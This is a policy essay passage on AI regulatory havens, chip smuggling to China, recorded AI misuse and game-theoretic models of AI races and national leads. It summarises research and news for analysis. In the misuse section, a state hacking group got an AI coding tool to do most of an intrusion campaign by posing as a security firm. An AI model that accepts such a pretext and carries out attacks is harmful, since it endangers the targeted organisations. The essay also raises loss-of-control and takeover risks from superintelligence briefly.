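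Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China itself by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute there, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch used two methods. The first added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second estimated how many dealers sell smuggled chips inside China and how many chips each one sells. The two results were fairly close, at 530,000 and 700,000. The least certain input is the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch could only place between 10% and 80%.

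Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China.

In the largest prosecution so far, the US Justice Department charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia-based servers through a front company. Prosecutors traced about $510 million of that to China in the indictment. Investigators are also looking at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, of which Nvidia could find about 86,000. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing processors reached China.

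On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips. He blamed "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), and denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything. He said the company had found no proof against Megaspeed, although its top lawyer had stopped sales to the firm after somebody blocked inspections. Lawmakers who questioned that lawyer separately thought he had contradicted Huang, KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports. Huang promised a new compliance officer and software to track chips.

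A hostile state may not need many chips for some aims. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months, and that most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia chief acknowledges chip smuggling to China* cites a CNBC report that the Chinese satellite company Chang Guang trained an image-analysis model on 16 Nvidia chips, and that its satellite technology was linked to Iranian surveillance of American bases. Nobody has established when the company bought those chips, so it may have bought them legally, but governments cannot realistically find every purchase that small.

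### Closing the rental gap

The Biden administration wrote a rule that would have limited chip rentals abroad, but the Trump administration never enforced it. On November 16, 2026 the Commerce Department issued a new one. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know gives more than a set amount of compute to a company headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 H100s. Suppliers also need a licence for almost any shipment of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. The Commerce Department may also punish countries that tolerate evasion, for instance by restricting imports from them.

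A haven that runs on imported chips depends on its suppliers. Within weeks of the rule, Nvidia's sellers warned cloud companies that they would get no chips if they rented any to Chinese clients, a much harsher line than the rule requires, according to Leon's *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU*. The Chinese developer Zhipu may have to delay its next flagship model into 2027, and its rival Moonshot could slow from a major release every six months to one a year or less if it loses all its foreign compute, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*.

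The rule still has gaps. Data centres abroad that already serve Chinese firms have until February 17, 2027 to get permission, and the Commerce Department will judge each request separately. The rule exempts compute used only to rank or recommend content, which is a large part of ByteDance's business and hard to check from outside. According to ChinaTalk, it also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States. A customer could hide behind a shell company or, as Tan points out, split a training run between several sites, although the rule counts the compute at linked data centres together.

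Tan also gives reasons for having left the gap open. Washington can use this threat only once, and Beijing may respond by restricting rare earths or speeding up its own chipmaking. American spies may also learn from watching Chinese developers work on American clouds. These arguments are about when to close a haven, and they assume that Washington can close it.

### Buying access through a middleman

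American developers don't offer their best hosted models in China, but people there use them anyway. Merchants on the shopping site Taobao sell ready-made accounts for Anthropic's Claude, and services known as transit stations relay Chinese users' questions through proxy servers abroad, according to NDTV. ChinaTalk reports that some of these services also sell their users' questions and Claude's answers as training data, which can help Chinese developers catch up. In September 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot of passing nearly 300,000 of its users' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as its own. China rejects such charges, but its regulators also have reason to dislike the trade, because it sends Chinese users' data to a foreign company.

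A criminal or an armed group could buy from the same sellers, but their access could end at any moment. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that barred foreigners, including those living in the United States, from using its new model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had no quick way to tell who was foreign, so it took the model offline for everyone three days after releasing it, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. The resellers lost access too. A similar order could not take an open-weight model away from people who had already downloaded it.

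### Recorded misuse

Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 describes a seller in Britain who used Claude to write ransomware, apparently without the skill to write it alone, and sold it for $400 to $1,200 a copy. It also describes North Korean workers who used Claude to get and do remote jobs at large American companies, earning money for their government. That November the company reported that a Chinese state group had used its coding tool against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. The hackers got the AI to help by posing as a security firm testing its clients' defences, and it did 80% to 90% of the work.

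None of these actors needed a country with weak AI rules. Anthropic doesn't serve customers in China or North Korea, so the users there had to get around its restrictions, and the seller was in Britain, which has working courts and police.

An OpenAI report from October 2025 described scam operations in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria that used ChatGPT to write messages and run their businesses. Weak or corrupt policing makes parts of Southeast Asia a haven for fraud, and stricter or looser AI laws in Europe would hardly change that.

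In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team found malware that used an AI model during the attack to write commands for searching a victim's computer and copying files. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group within Russian military intelligence. The model was Qwen, an open-weight model from China's Alibaba. The malware accessed it through Hugging Face, an ordinary American website that hosts open models.

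There is less evidence on armed groups, and the best-documented cases involve individuals. Police said the American soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 had used ChatGPT to look up information on explosives.

This record is biased because companies that host models can see only what happens on their own machines. They have no logs from people who run open-weight models on private computers, so open weights probably play a larger part than these cases suggest.

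### How fast a million-dollar task gets cheap

Some kinds of misuse are still too expensive for gangs, but they won't be for long. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), written for Epoch AI, calculates the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or roughly 13-fold a year.

If the cost keeps falling 13-fold a year, a task that costs $1 million to run today will cost about $77,000 in a year and $5,900 in two. It will reach $1,000 in log 1,000 ÷ log 13 = 2.7 years, or about two years and eight months. A hacking campaign that only a government would pay for in December 2026 could be within a small gang's budget by the summer of 2029.

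The cost of achieving a given score falls by an average of 66% a quarter when a model first reaches it, but by only 32% a quarter two years later, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. The cost of the task would fall to $1,000 in 19 months at the faster rate and in four and a half years at the slower one. If the pace eased evenly from one to the other over two years and then held, it would take a little under three years. Companies may also train their models to do well on the tests, so the cost of useful work could be falling more slowly than the cost of a given score.

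These are all costs of running models. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that in January 2025 an OpenAI model needed 30 cents a question to score 75% on a hard science test, and that less than 18 months later a newer OpenAI model did it for 0.04 cents a question. Customers only had to switch models, but OpenAI had to train the new one first, and the cost of training a frontier model has been rising. So cheaper AI won't let a gang build a frontier model in a haven or anywhere else. OpenAI also hosts both models, so the savings go only to people it will serve, until somebody publishes an open-weight model that is as good and as cheap.

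### Weights or territory

Released weights matter far more to criminals and armed groups than access to a lightly regulated country. These groups will never train a frontier model, but they can run a published one anywhere, and doing so takes less money each year. The same is true of governments without a serious AI industry, such as North Korea's, at least until they can rent or smuggle chips on a large scale.

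China is the exception. It has engineers and money but too few advanced chips, and open-weight models only let a country match what others have already released. To get ahead, Chinese developers need large amounts of compute, and third countries have supplied a good part of it.

A country that worries mainly about gangs and terrorists would therefore gain little from going after havens, and not much from banning open weights alone, since Chinese models would replace its own within about six months. The United States hasn't tried even a narrow ban. The Biden rule, which was never enforced, included a control on exporting the weights of advanced models, but the November 2026 rule removed it, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

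Companies could still stop releasing open weights for commercial reasons. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, partly because they give their best models away. If they stopped, people refused service by every developer would depend much more on resellers, and it would matter again which countries let resellers operate.

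## How a race pushes developers to take risks

An AI developer that fears falling behind has a reason to skimp on safety, because the staff and compute it uses to test one model could go into building the next. If strict rules in one country help a rival abroad catch up, both developers may become less careful, even if neither is hostile. But if the rules take a competitor out of the race, the remaining developers may feel less pressure to hurry. Researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, to try to work out which effect is larger.

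### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a contest between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability s, where s is the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

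The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is large, teams differ so much in ability that skipping precautions rarely changes who wins. The enmity e measures how much a team minds losing. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anybody causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

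Suppose no team knows how capable anybody is, itself included. All the teams then face the same choice and pick the same s. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs it ε/n. Nobody wants to change course when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

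s = μ/(ne), or s = 1 if that formula gives more than 1.

Game theorists call such a resting point a Nash equilibrium. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose s = 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose s = 1/5, which raises it to 80%. If enmity (e) falls to 0.5, five teams choose s = 2/5, which cuts the chance to 60%, and two teams choose complete safety. That last result is unrealistic because it depends on the assumption that a team can make its AI perfectly safe just by accepting a delay, and nobody knows how to do that.

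Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams learn more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the model, it is always safest for teams to know nothing about anyone's capability, because they then have to choose their precautions for the average case, which makes them more careful. When everyone's capability is public, the most capable team wins, but its level of safety is limited to its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams. A leader with a rival just behind it therefore takes almost no precautions, while one far ahead can take its time. If μ is the maximum capability, the average gap between the best two teams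 is μ/3 when there are two teams and μ/6 when there are five, so most leaders are under pressure.

The practical advice is mostly to merge teams and build trust between those that remain. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Adding teams then makes the race safer, because only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

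### When rules help and when they only slow things down

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) asked in *To regulate or not* when a government should step in. In their model, successful strategies spread much as traits do in evolution, because developers copy whichever competitors are doing best instead of calculating an equilibrium. Some developers always take precautions, some never do, and some start out careful and then do whatever their rival did last. Developers who skip precautions work k times as fast, but with probability p they lose everything they have earned.

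When two developers race for a final prize that is close and far larger than any income along the way, they share the prize if both are careful. If both are careless, they share it k times as soon but run a risk p of losing it. Both are better off being careful when k(1 − p) is less than 1, which means p is above 1 − 1/k. But a careful developer who meets a careless one gets nothing, while the careless one takes the whole prize. Carelessness therefore spreads by imitation unless p is above the higher threshold of 1 − 1/(3k).

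If careless work is 1.5 times as fast, the two limits on risk are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers take precautions without being told to. Between 33% and 78%, they all end up careless even though they would all be better off careful, so a rule that enforces precautions helps everyone. Han and colleagues conclude that below 33%, careless work is best for everyone and a rule would only delay useful inventions. Adding more developers raises the upper limit until no level of risk makes them take precautions voluntarily.

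When the prize is a long way off, developers depend on income from sales. Most of them then work carefully because customers might discover unsafe work. Where the risk is small, Han and colleagues would encourage developers to take more of it.

Their warning that rules can do harm is fair for ordinary products, but a one-in-three chance of disaster is alarming to leave unregulated. They can recommend against rules even then because they count only the effects on developers. Even in the version where a disaster hurts several parties, all of them are competitors in the race. If a disaster also harms the public, rules become worthwhile at a much lower risk.

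### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People who think a halt is impossible often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The alternative is to describe it as a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only if they cooperate, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each will hunt the stag if sure that the other will.

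Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, found a simple condition that separates the two games. Two countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most of the work that people do with their minds. Each chooses its normal pace or a faster and riskier one. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. A country that holds back while its rival races has a chance x of being first, which is less than a half. If either of them races, both pay a cost c for the extra danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

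(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Take A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2, which make the left side 2.4. If the danger costs 1, the countries face these payoffs, with Country 1's first:

| c = 1 | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 6, 6 | 2.6, 7.4 |
| Country 1 races | 7.4, 2.6 | 5, 5 |

Country 1 gets 7.4 instead of 6 by racing against a country that holds back, and 5 instead of 2.6 by racing against one that races. It races either way, and so does Country 2, so both get 5 when they could have had 6. If the danger costs 4, the table changes:

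| c = 4 | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 6, 6 | −0.4, 4.4 |
| Country 1 races | 4.4, −0.4 | 2, 2 |

Racing against a country that holds back now brings only 4.4, less than the 6 from holding back too, so restraint is the best answer to restraint. Racing is still the best answer to racing, so two suspicious countries could go on racing indefinitely. The only difference from the other table is that the countries think a disaster would be worse.

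In a prisoner's dilemma, a treaty therefore needs penalties, because each side can gain by cheating. In a stag hunt, it mainly needs a way to show each side that the other is complying.

Abraham and colleagues also modeled the countries choosing repeatedly, with AGI arriving at an unknown date. Restraint can then last even if a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, provided that AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, that careful development brings greater benefits in the meantime, and that each country can see what the other is doing. In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) added dangers that build up as development continues and found that these too could make cooperation possible.

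### Which game superintelligence would be

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. For the sake of argument, they accept the beliefs of those who support racing, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage and that governments know this.

Some argue that if superintelligence could defeat a superpower's armed forces, each country should prefer that nobody builds it, even if that country could build it first. A rival would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack before it was finished. The system could also defeat its owner's armed forces, so losing control of it would be as dangerous as losing the race. And the few people in charge of it would have enough power to overthrow their own democracy.

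They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each if both countries hold back and 1 each if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and the one it leaves behind gets 0. Suppose a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability q. Holding back is worth 10q to it and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so it should hold back whenever q is more than 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman say that inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. But the threshold is this low largely because of the 10, which they chose as an illustration. The same calculation for the table above with c = 4 gives a threshold of 60%, and few governments would be 60% sure that a rival will hold back if inspections were poor.

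Katzke and Futerman also give a good argument against their own position. In it, the United States is 90% confident that it could control a superintelligence, and thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If American leaders regard Chinese domination as no better than extinction, they will accept a 10% chance of ruin to avoid a 20% chance. But the 20% isn't fixed. An agreement that brought it below 10% would reverse the choice, as long as American leaders believed the risk had fallen that far.

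*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) takes the other side and treats the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. It defines a country's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone always becomes less secure. That result depends on the formula having no term for disaster. The paper leaves disaster out because it considers defeat by a rival an immediate threat and loss of control a distant one. Governments may well think the same way, and if they do, they will behave as though they were in a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the real odds of disaster are.

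Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any treaty would be unstable because breaking out of it would be too easy and a side that fell months behind might never catch up. An online essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, answers with a model in which the winner either dominates the loser or loses control and ruins both. If a disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, the race is a stag hunt whenever the chance of disaster is above 10%, meaning each side does best to hold back as long as the other does. That threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose the race.

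This only partly answers Aschenbrenner's worry, because a country needs more trust in its rival when losing would be worse. In the essay's model, with a 20% chance of disaster, a country should hold back if it is at least 44% sure its rival will too, assuming defeat is as bad as victory is good. If defeat is five times as bad, it needs to be 71% sure.

A stag hunt also requires both governments to see the danger. With these numbers, a government that puts the chance of disaster at 2% will race even if it is certain that its rival won't, and the rival then has to race too.

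### Secrecy and suspicion

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can each change speed at any moment. Knowledge of how to make AI safe grows at a steady rate, and whenever the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, there is some chance per unit of time of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When that chance is low, the firms race. When it is high, a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival won't, so racing cannot last. In between, the firms may race or pace themselves. In one such case, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it keeps racing. This small gap is enough to keep both firms racing, although both would earn more if they paced themselves.

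Fudenberg and Koh then let firms keep new models secret for a while. In the middle range, pacing survives only if that period is short, because a longer one lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before its rivals respond. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but their teams choose only once and can learn only how close their rivals are, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see that a rival has broken its word and respond. An inspector who could certify that a developer hasn't sped up, without revealing how far along it is, would let rivals detect cheating without the danger that comes from knowing how close the race is.

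Suspicion can start a race even when nobody wants one. A country that strengthens its defences may look as if it is preparing to attack, so its neighbour arms itself, and both end up less safe. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, and it is worst when others can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. That distinction is hard to make with AI, because a model that finds security holes in a country's own software can also find them in other countries' software.

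Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that politicians who talk of a race with China are helping to create one, because each side treats the other's spending as proof of hostile aims. Katzke and Futerman make a similar point about Amodei, who called in 2024 for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". That would sound defensive in Washington but aggressive in Beijing. Changing the vocabulary won't remove the problem, though, because China would still see the data centres.

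### A careless entrant and a careful leaver

The haven claim is about a change in who is competing, and Armstrong's formula gives the effect of adding a team. With μ = 1, e = 1 and nobody's capability known, a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, and a sixth raises it from 80% to 83%. The newcomer doesn't have to be more reckless than the others, because its arrival makes every team cut corners. If strict rules in one country led to a new frontier developer elsewhere while the existing ones carried on, the world would be more dangerous.

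By the same formula, the world becomes safer when a team leaves the race, contrary to the haven claim. But this result depends on Armstrong's assumption that the teams are all alike and cut corners only because they are competing. The haven claim is about rivals who would be careless anyway.

The rules of the model can handle that case too, although the original paper doesn't. Take two equally able teams with e = 1, and compare a rival that cuts corners only to win with one that always runs an 80% risk:

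| What the careful team does | Chance of disaster if the rival is careless only to win | Chance of disaster if the rival always runs an 80% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Races, with the safety level that suits it best | 50% | 74% |
| Stays in but takes every precaution | 12% | 78% |
| Leaves | 0% | 80% |

Against a rival that responds to pressure, leaving is best, and obeying strict rules without leaving is nearly as good. The rival then wins two times out of three, but it can be fairly careful. Against a rival that is reckless by nature, leaving is the worst choice, which fits the haven claim. But staying lowers the total risk only from 80% to 74%, because the careful team has to run a 60% risk itself to have a reasonable chance of winning. Staying would help more if the careful team were far ahead, because it could then win without cutting corners on safety.

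Premise 3 of the haven claim, that the new leaders would be less careful, is therefore not enough, because they would also have to stay careless when the pressure eased. Some might. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed worries about safety. But much carelessness is a response to competition. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human players chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and that they reacted to their opponent's last move. Their attitudes to risk alone didn't explain their choices. The experiment was a simplified game, though, and companies and countries may behave differently.

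Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modelled a leading country and a lagging one in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* Each country can race or pause, and one that races and wins faces a 15% risk of disaster. In one possible outcome, which they call "subversion", the leader pauses out of caution and the laggard takes the chance to race. The haven claim is the same argument applied to companies.

Suppose the winner takes everything, and the laggard has only a 5% chance of winning when both countries make the same choice. By their formulas, if the leader pauses and the laggard races, the laggard's chance rises to 18%, but the chance of disaster falls from 15% to under 3%. The laggard will race unless it thinks losing control is about four times as bad as winning is good. If the countries are level, each will match the other's pause once it thinks losing control is 1.6 times as bad as winning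 is good. It will pause without trusting the other only if it thinks losing control is nearly nine times as bad as winning is good.

A country that pauses in the model can still win, so its "pause" is closer to what Amodei calls pacing. If the country really halted, the laggard's chance of winning would be much higher than 18%.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the speed and risk of a race between three AI companies, from when AI can automate the engineering of new models to when it surpasses human experts in every field. Gan assumes that this takes 18 months if the companies race, with a 75% chance of catastrophe, based on a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under a common limit on how much compute each company may spend on making models more capable, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. Because the racing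 figures are assumptions, the comparison matters more than the numbers.

If one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets much less than the full benefit. Requiring all three companies to put a quarter of their compute into safety, while leaving them free to race, reduces the risk only to 54%.

The slow path is safer because it leaves more time for safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that if capabilities grow twice as fast, each generation of AI has half as long to help with this research before the next one replaces it, so less of the research is complete at every stage.

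Gan also finds that companies would slow to the common pace on their own if they all published their discoveries immediately, because none could get ahead. But that would give foreign rivals the same discoveries. If the companies also published their model weights, criminals and armed groups would get the models too, so publishing to slow the race could increase misuse.

### What the models leave out

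These results depend on numbers that nobody knows, especially how likely a disaster is and how much harm it would do. Most of the models also assume that everyone agrees on those numbers. They treat a country as one player with settled aims, but Roussel and colleagues note that an American government faces an election every four years and may choose what helps it win the next one. The models also usually assume that the loser stops once the other side wins, when a real loser could keep going and cause the disaster later.

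Abraham and colleagues list ways in which rushing might be self-defeating. Haste could cause small accidents that turn the public against AI and slow the country that rushed. A country in second place might also do well by copying the leader cheaply, which would give it less reason to race.

Models of AI races leave out gangs and terrorists because these groups aren't trying to be first. A race affects them only indirectly, when a hurried developer releases a dangerous AI model or fails to secure a model's weights.

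## What a lead in AI is worth

Countries put up with the dangers of a race because they think losing it would be worse. Premise 4 of the haven claim is the same assumption, that whoever gets ahead can endanger the careful country. Dario Amodei and most leading American politicians agree on this but want very different policies.

### What American leaders want to win

Vice President JD Vance warned that if America pauses AI to work on safety, Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI under Chinese control. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who ordered the armed forces to build AI into many of their systems, said that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that don't fully pursue the goals people intend. Arbel and Tokson quote both men as examples of the thinking behind the White House's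 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, which called for cutting red tape. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in June 2026 that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office.

President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson both say they want guardrails, as long as these don't make America lose its lead. Trump called people who warn about AI "very negative forces", according to Chen's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites Reuters.

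Amodei agrees with Bessent about the danger. In remarks quoted in Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), he argues that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would take alignment risks that American companies avoid. He adds that even if nothing went wrong, those projects could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. He concludes that American companies should slow down, but by no more than their lead over China. He also wants governments to keep that lead "as large as possible" by refusing to sell China advanced chips, stopping smugglers and preventing unauthorised distillation, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he suggested that a country two years ahead might spend six months of its lead on making its AI safe.

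Amodei treats a lead as time a country can use to be careful, while Hegseth treats it as something the country will lose unless it hurries. Both could be right if the lead is short.

The Trump administration hasn't behaved as though a Chinese lead would be a catastrophe. Trump has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200 chips, which Beijing has mostly declined in order to build up its own chip industry. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Selling chips to China helps the US win if the goal is market share, but it would help China in a race to superintelligence.

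### Why a lag might be dangerous

Armies want AI partly for its speed. A side whose machines can find a target and choose a response in seconds has an advantage over one whose officers need minutes. Arbel and Tokson note that Russia and Ukraine already use drones that can identify and destroy targets without a person's explicit permission.

Prasad and Welch argue in *AI Race* that the economic effects could matter more in a long war. Germany and Japan had better-equipped forces early in the Second World War, but the Allies' bigger economies let them replace their losses and recover from mistakes. America's car industry helped the country build tanks and planes. If AI made one country's factories and laboratories much more productive, that country would have a similar advantage.

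A lead of only a few months probably matters most in hacking. A country with a better model for finding security holes can break into its rival's networks, and can repair its own software before the rival has an equally good model. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic gave cyber capabilities as the reason a lead of six to nine months "really matters". But a country has to finish the repairs in those months for the lead to protect it. If a power company takes two years to update its control systems, a six-month lead does little to protect it.

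Some of the fears are about political influence rather than military power. Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense, told the Carnegie Endowment that if China dominated AI, people around the world would use models that promote the Communist Party's values. That seems like a real harm, but a much smaller one than conquest.

The most serious fear is that one country might get so far ahead in AI that nobody could ever resist it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a lead big enough to dominate the world a decisive strategic advantage. He thought that whether a project gained one depended mainly on how fast AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that took decades, several projects would probably stay close together. If it took days or weeks, the leading project could finish the transition before its nearest rival had begun it, even if the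 rival was only a few months behind.

Recursive self-improvement is the likeliest way for this to happen. Suppose two developers follow the same path, one of them six months behind the other, and that each developer's AI doubles in capability during its first year. The gap then depends on how progress continues. The table gives the leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's:

| Months since the leader started | AI improves by the same amount every month | Capability doubles every year | Each doubling takes half as long as the last |
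|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 1.25 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 21 | 1.22 | 1.41 | 3 |
| 23 | 1.21 | 1.41 | 7 |

When progress is steady, the lead slowly stops mattering. When capability doubles every year, the leader stays ahead by the same proportion. A six-month lag becomes enormous only in the last column. There the leader's AI would become infinitely capable in month 24, which is impossible, so something would have to slow its progress before then. It's unclear how far ahead the leader would be when that happened.

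Arbel and Tokson expect the slowdown to come early. They point out that extra computing power has brought smaller and smaller gains, and that self-improving AI will still need chips, factories and electricity, which China can build quickly. Once the leader's progress levels off, a follower on the same path reaches the same level six months later. So even in the last column, the lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses those months to stop the follower.

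### What the leader could do with it

Arbel and Tokson see no finish line in AI like the moon landing, with which America ended the space race. A country could win for good only by conquering its rival, wrecking the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. Anything less would leave the two countries competing indefinitely. The essayist Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, asks supporters of racing what they would do after reaching AGI a year or two before China, and whether they would stand by while it caught up.

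In 2024, Amodei proposed that democracies restrict their rivals' access to chips and build stronger armed forces, then offer authoritarian countries a share of AI's economic benefits in return for becoming more democratic. China's leaders seem unlikely to accept, because they would have to give up power.

Prasad and Welch agree that the race has no end, but they conclude that each country therefore has to worry about its position all the time, as Britain and Germany worried about their navies before 1914. This is a fair reply to Arbel and Tokson, who show that a lead won't last but not that falling behind is harmless in the meantime. It doesn't, however, support the claim that one slip would be fatal, since a country that falls behind in an endless race can catch up.

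Nuclear weapons limit what a country leading in AI could do to a rival that has them. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find a country's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or stop every missile it fires. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures would defeat such attempts, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. A missile defence would have to be almost perfect, because China has at least 600 nuclear warheads, and if it fired 600, a system that stopped 99% would still let six through. Many Chinese nuclear systems aren't connected to networks, Arbel and Tokson add, so hackers couldn't easily disable them.

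Nuclear deterrence is a strong reason not to fear outright conquest, at least while AI falls short of superintelligence. Nobody can say with confidence what a superintelligent system could do. Deterrence also doesn't prevent theft or hacking, and countries without nuclear weapons have less protection. A Chinese lead would endanger Taiwan much more than the United States.

Leads might also start wars. Prasad and Welch worry that if China caught up with America but didn't expect to stay level, Xi Jinping might attack Taiwan while he had the chance. A 2025 report by FP Analytics, which Bauschard cites, warned that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI companies if it thought they were close to AGI. More American progress would reduce the first risk but increase the second.

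### Whether a lead lasts

Arbel and Tokson doubt that a lead in AI would last because AI knowledge spreads quickly. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it said little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later.

Arbel and Tokson also discuss two technologies whose leaders have stayed ahead for decades. The Dutch company ASML has been the only seller of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest details on computer chips. The United States put its first stealth aircraft into service in 1983, and China's first stealth fighter followed in 2017. They say that these leads depend on factories, huge investments and skills that people learn only by doing the work, while AI spreads through papers, online services and researchers who change jobs.

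Frontier models need chips that manufacturers make with ASML's machines, so the part of America's lead that comes from computing power is as hard to copy as those machines. This is why Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the most important factor the government could control. An American lead in chips could last for years, much longer than a lead in methods, which might vanish within months.

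Stealth aircraft also show what even a very long lead can and cannot do. They helped America defeat Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons, in 1991. But nuclear-armed China never became an American dependency in 34 years without a stealth fighter.

### Ahead in what?

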